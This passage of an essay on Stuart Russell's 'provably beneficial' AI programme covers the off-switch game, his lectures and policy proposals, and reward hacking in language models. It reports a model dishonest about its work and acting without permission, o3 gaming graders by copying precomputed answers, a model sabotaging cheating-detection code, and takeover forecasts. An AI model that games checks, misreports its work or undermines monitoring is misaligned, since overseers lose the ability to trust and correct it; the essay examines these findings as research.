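To help the standard method in the experiment, the team tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building, an incentive that the shared score removes.

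### People who err, change and disagree

To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine needs assumptions about how the two are related. Laidlaw and colleagues got their worst assistants when they trained them with simulated people who played almost perfectly. The best assistants were trained with simulations that combined planning with habits copied from recordings of real players.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the problem with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee wanted to win, but some of his moves led to defeat because he couldn't calculate far enough ahead. It would be silly to infer from those moves that he wanted to lose. Russell argues that machines must learn how human minds work, including their limits and emotions, to identify the preferences behind people's mistakes.

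The answer is reasonable for Go, where everyone knows what the players are trying to do. It is less convincing for someone who keeps putting off a medical check-up. That person may want the check-up but be bad at planning, or may prefer not to know. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and a machine that picks the wrong one will be confident but unhelpful. The machine could ask, but people are often mistaken about themselves.

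Preferences also change, whereas θ stays fixed throughout the 2016 game. If designers score the machine by the preferences a person has at the end, it can raise its score by making the person easier to please, which Russell accuses social media feeds of doing. If they use the preferences the person has at the start, the machine may hold a 40-year-old to the wishes they had at 20. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests looking at people's preferences about how their preferences change. For example, someone may be glad to have education alter their tastes but object to advertising that does the same. The penalty in his recommender experiments with Carroll is a more concrete remedy. Neither idea settles which influences are acceptable, and a machine that talks to someone every day will inevitably influence them.

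The off-switch result can fail when the machine serves more than one person. Suppose an action is worth +30 to Ann and −20 to Ben, and the machine gives their interests equal weight. The action has a total value of +10, but if Ben holds the switch, he will turn the machine off. His decision is rational, but the machine can learn only Ben's preferences from it. The 2016 paper leaves groups with competing aims to future work.

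In the book, Russell gives a broadly utilitarian answer, that the machine should give everyone's preferences equal weight. He rejects a machine loyal only to its owner, because it would serve the owner at other people's expense. He draws on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a consistent decision-maker who respects unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. The theorem doesn't specify the weights or provide a way to tell whether Ann's +30 and Ben's −20 are on the same scale. Russell also sees a practical difficulty. A household robot that cared equally about everyone might leave its owner without dinner to go and help hungry people abroad, so few people would buy one.

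### What "provably beneficial" would require

Russell calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI. According to CHAI, he used the phrase as the title of his May 2020 Turing Lecture. King (2020), reporting on a Russell talk for UC San Diego, describes the three principles behind the goal as "informal".

So far, the proofs are about small models. In the basic off-switch game, a robot with sound beliefs never loses by deferring to a rational person, provided that asking has no downside of its own and the person knows at least as much as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the person and robot can play an assistance game optimally using only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, which makes such games easier to solve. They ended the 2016 paper hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but they did not prove that any machine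 would.

A proof about a real machine would need much more. The machine's initial beliefs would have to allow for what people actually want, even if its designers never thought of it. Its program would have to approximate the mathematics closely enough for the guarantee to hold, because exact solutions are infeasible for anything much larger than a toy problem. The guarantee would also have to cover long series of decisions that affect many people, and somebody would have to decide beforehand how to weigh those people's preferences against one another.

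Mathematicians and computer-checked proofs could help with much of this, and AI has made both far more productive. But neither can establish how people's choices relate to what they want. A theorem has to assume some relationship, and only studying real people can show whether that assumption is true.

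## How the argument changed, and whether it fits today's AI

Russell had worked out most of this proposal by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The leading AI systems since then have been language models, which are first trained to imitate text, and nobody writes down a goal for them. So he has had to explain how an argument about badly chosen objectives applies to them. Two Berkeley lectures, from April 2023 and October 2025, can be compared to see how his argument changed, though neither is confirmed to be an episode of Berkeley Talks.

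### The lectures of 2023 and 2025

The core of the argument hardly changed. In "How Not To Destroy The World With AI", on 5 April 2023, Russell said the field had to "get rid of the standard model" and proposed the assistance game in its place. He said a machine that plays this game well defers to people's requests, is cautious where it is unsure of their preferences and, in the extreme case, lets them switch it off. He skipped the proof for lack of time and gave the result in its simplest form, which leaves out the case where the person makes mistakes and the result can fail.

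He also had doubts about the word "alignment", because it suggests that engineers could match a machine to human preferences once, "and then off they go". He thinks this will never happen, because whole areas of possible experience are still unknown to everyone. People don't know their own preferences in those areas, so a machine can't learn them from behaviour.

Two weeks before the lecture, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter, signed by Russell, that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, and Berkeley's AI research lab hosted the lecture, the first of four on the status and future of AI. Near the end of the recording, Russell says that imitating people doesn't make a language model safe.

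The second lecture, "AI: What's To Be Done?", was scheduled for 90 minutes on 21 October 2025 in Sutardja Dai Hall. Russell doesn't mention language models in the abstract. He promises "technical and regulatory directions" that would ensure human flourishing. In the 2023 abstract, he had asked only researchers to act, calling for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". In an undated abstract for a talk at UC Irvine, he makes the same point about Turing as in 2025, but the only remedy he names is a new kind of AI.

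The word "regulatory" is limited evidence that Russell's argument changed, since the two lectures had different settings. The 2025 lecture was part of UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab among the sponsors, and the 2023 lecture was part of a research seminar series. Russell was also making demands of Congress well before 2025.

Russell's estimates of when general-purpose AI will arrive are vaguer than his reputation suggests. In a lecture more than ten years before his interview with The Edge, he warned that it would be the biggest event in human history and might end that history. But the only rough figure he gave in *Human Compatible* was eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. The 2023 abstract gives the timing as "eventually". In May 2023, he told CNN that language models could bring general-purpose AI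 a step closer.

In January 2026 he was still sceptical of claims that AI outperforms people, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar he gave that month. He cited Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer service staff with AI and reversed the decision six months later. He expected organisations to overrate such systems, hand work over to them and "just gradually fall apart". His scepticism has held up poorly for software work, but his worry about handing over too much doesn't depend on it, since an organisation can lose control even to a mediocre system.

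### What he asks of governments

In July 2023 Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. He also wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and recalls of systems that break the rules.

Most of this was still on Russell's list at the webinar, which he gave as president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association's policy priorities include the right to know, limits on autonomous weapons, and "red lines" to prevent AI systems from replicating themselves, advising on bioweapons or impersonating people. It also wants to keep conversations with AI private and to stop AI systems from making children emotionally dependent on them.

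Russell puts most weight on requiring companies to prove that their systems are safe before deployment, as with buildings and aircraft engines, rather than fining them after the harm. The acceptable risk would depend on the harm. Impersonating a person once a month might be tolerable, but for human extinction he suggested a limit of perhaps one in 100 million a year. He contrasted this with a 20% probability of extinction. Spread evenly over a century, 20% comes to about 0.2% a year, more than 200,000 times his limit.

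According to Stellar Moments, he also made a strong case for liability. If companies had to pay for the harm their systems do, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety measures. He pointed out that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, after early home wiring caused fires and electrocutions. He also cited Boeing's 737 Max. In his account, Boeing bypassed proper certification, two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost about $80 billion.

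The Boeing case is better evidence for certification than for liability. Boeing could expect to pay for crashes, and that didn't stop it from taking the risk. Liability is even weaker against human extinction, the outcome Russell fears most, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue. Liability seems most useful for ordinary harms that insurers can count and price.

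Russell's most ambitious proposal is to have computer chips check software before running it. A developer would attach a proof that a program obeys certain rules, and the chip would run the program only after verifying the proof. No central authority would have to approve each program. Russell starts with hardware because anyone can copy software for free and publish it anonymously, while making advanced chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars in equipment. The engineers he consulted were "reasonably optimistic", but someone would first have to express each rule in a form a chip can check. That looks feasible for "does not copy itself to another computer" and very hard for "does not help anyone make a bioweapon", which depends on what an answer means and who is reading it.

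### His public statements in 2026

Russell's tone sharpened during the year. In February, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that technology executives were risking human extinction. In June, he said humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). This is gloomier than the October 2025 abstract, in which doom was avoidable, but the two are compatible if people can still change course.

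Russell's most recent comment came in the week after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The headline may be consistent with his own programme, though it sounds like a retreat from it. He had already said in 2023 that nobody would ever align a machine once and for all, and had offered the assistance game as a way to live with that.

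The model's faults bear directly on the proposal. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In an assistance game, a machine that is unsure what the user wants gains by asking. OpenAI's training evidently didn't teach the model to do this reliably. But the company found the faults in testing and withheld the model, roughly as LeCun said sensible engineers would.

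### Goals that nobody wrote down

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Training penalises it by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. People chose this fixed objective, but a model scores well on it by imitating millions of writers who wanted different things, so we can infer very little from the objective about what the finished system will try to do.

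Suppose one in ten of the sales emails in the training text falsely claims that stock is running out. If the model gives such a claim probability *q*, its average penalty is

−0.9 log(1 − *q*) − 0.1 log *q*,

which is lowest at *q* = 0.1. The best possible imitator therefore lies in one email out of ten, as the salespeople did.

Russell based his own account, in the 2023 lecture, on two kinds of goal. A common goal is one that anybody can achieve to everyone's satisfaction, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change. An indexical goal is tied to whoever has it. If Russell wants coffee, a robot should learn to make him a cup, not to drink coffee itself. That mistake would be harmless with coffee, but people also want money, status and power for themselves, and Russell concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment" because a capable machine that wanted those things for itself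 would be dangerous.

CNN quoted Russell in 2023 as saying that "we don't know" whether language models have internal goals. In a written statement for the US Senate, he said that one should expect a system trained to imitate people to have human-like objectives, but that nobody can determine what they are or when they might take effect.

This changes the argument. Midas states his wish, so anyone can see what was wrong with it, but with a language model there is no stated wish to inspect. Premise 1, that people give the machine its objective, no longer holds in the simple sense, and the danger now comes from goals that training produced by accident. The conclusion may still hold, but it now needs evidence about what models learn, which the original argument didn't need.

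The researcher Matthew Barnett took a hopeful view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, a task that earlier writers on AI risk had expected to be very hard. Russell's lecture gives this some support. He described humanity's written record as one of people doing things and "other people being upset about it", all of it useful evidence about preferences. Language models have been trained on a large share of that record. A user who asks one to tidy a folder usually doesn't have to tell it to keep the tax returns.

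### Rewards and cheating

Prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then reward the model for answers that people rate highly or that pass an automated check, such as code that passes a set of tests. This is much closer to the standard model, because the ratings and tests stand in for what people want and can be wrong.

Suppose an agent can't finish a task. An honest report of partial work earns 0.3 points. A faked success earns 1 point if the grader misses the fake and 0 if the grader catches it. Faking scores higher on average whenever the grader catches fewer than 70% of fakes, and training will then strengthen whatever tendencies led to the faking.

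Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised this worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to a Forbes Australia article that month, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, he is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat to get those scores. He sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The cheating is well documented, but his forecast is a judgement that goes well beyond that evidence.

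*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI systems, reports how often OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring of its tasks. It did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a set of general software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. METR attributes the gap to o3 being able to see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program, and it wrote code that found the correct answer the grader had already calculated and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

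Those ten answers are a problem for the hopeful reading because o3 could identify what the user wanted and still did something else. They don't refute Barnett, who claimed only that models can judge outcomes, but they show that this ability doesn't guarantee a model will act on its judgment. The rates are specific to a model from early 2025 and to tasks whose scoring it could exploit.

A second experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, tested whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways. The team gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding exercises that they knew allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave on other tasks. When they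 asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

The team then repeated the training with a line in the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The scoring was the same in both versions, so the score alone can't explain the difference. The team suggests that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission removed this association. This fits Russell's 2023 account of human-like objectives better than the example of the coffee robot, which would do the same thing whatever anybody had said about cheating. Since the team set out to produce a cheating model, the 12% isn't an estimate for models that companies release.

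By January 2026, Russell's doubts had moved from the objective AI is given to the way it is built. He compared AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people or dropping them in the ocean, and the breeders say they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how birds work. He suggested that training "a giant black box" may not allow the guarantees people need.

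Russell's own proposal would also have trouble meeting that standard. The Minecraft assistant he helped develop relies on a neural network to guess what the person is building, and nobody can prove that its guesses will be sound in a new situation. An assistance game specifies what a machine should try to do, but Russell's demand for proof before deployment would also require engineers to show that the machine they built does it.
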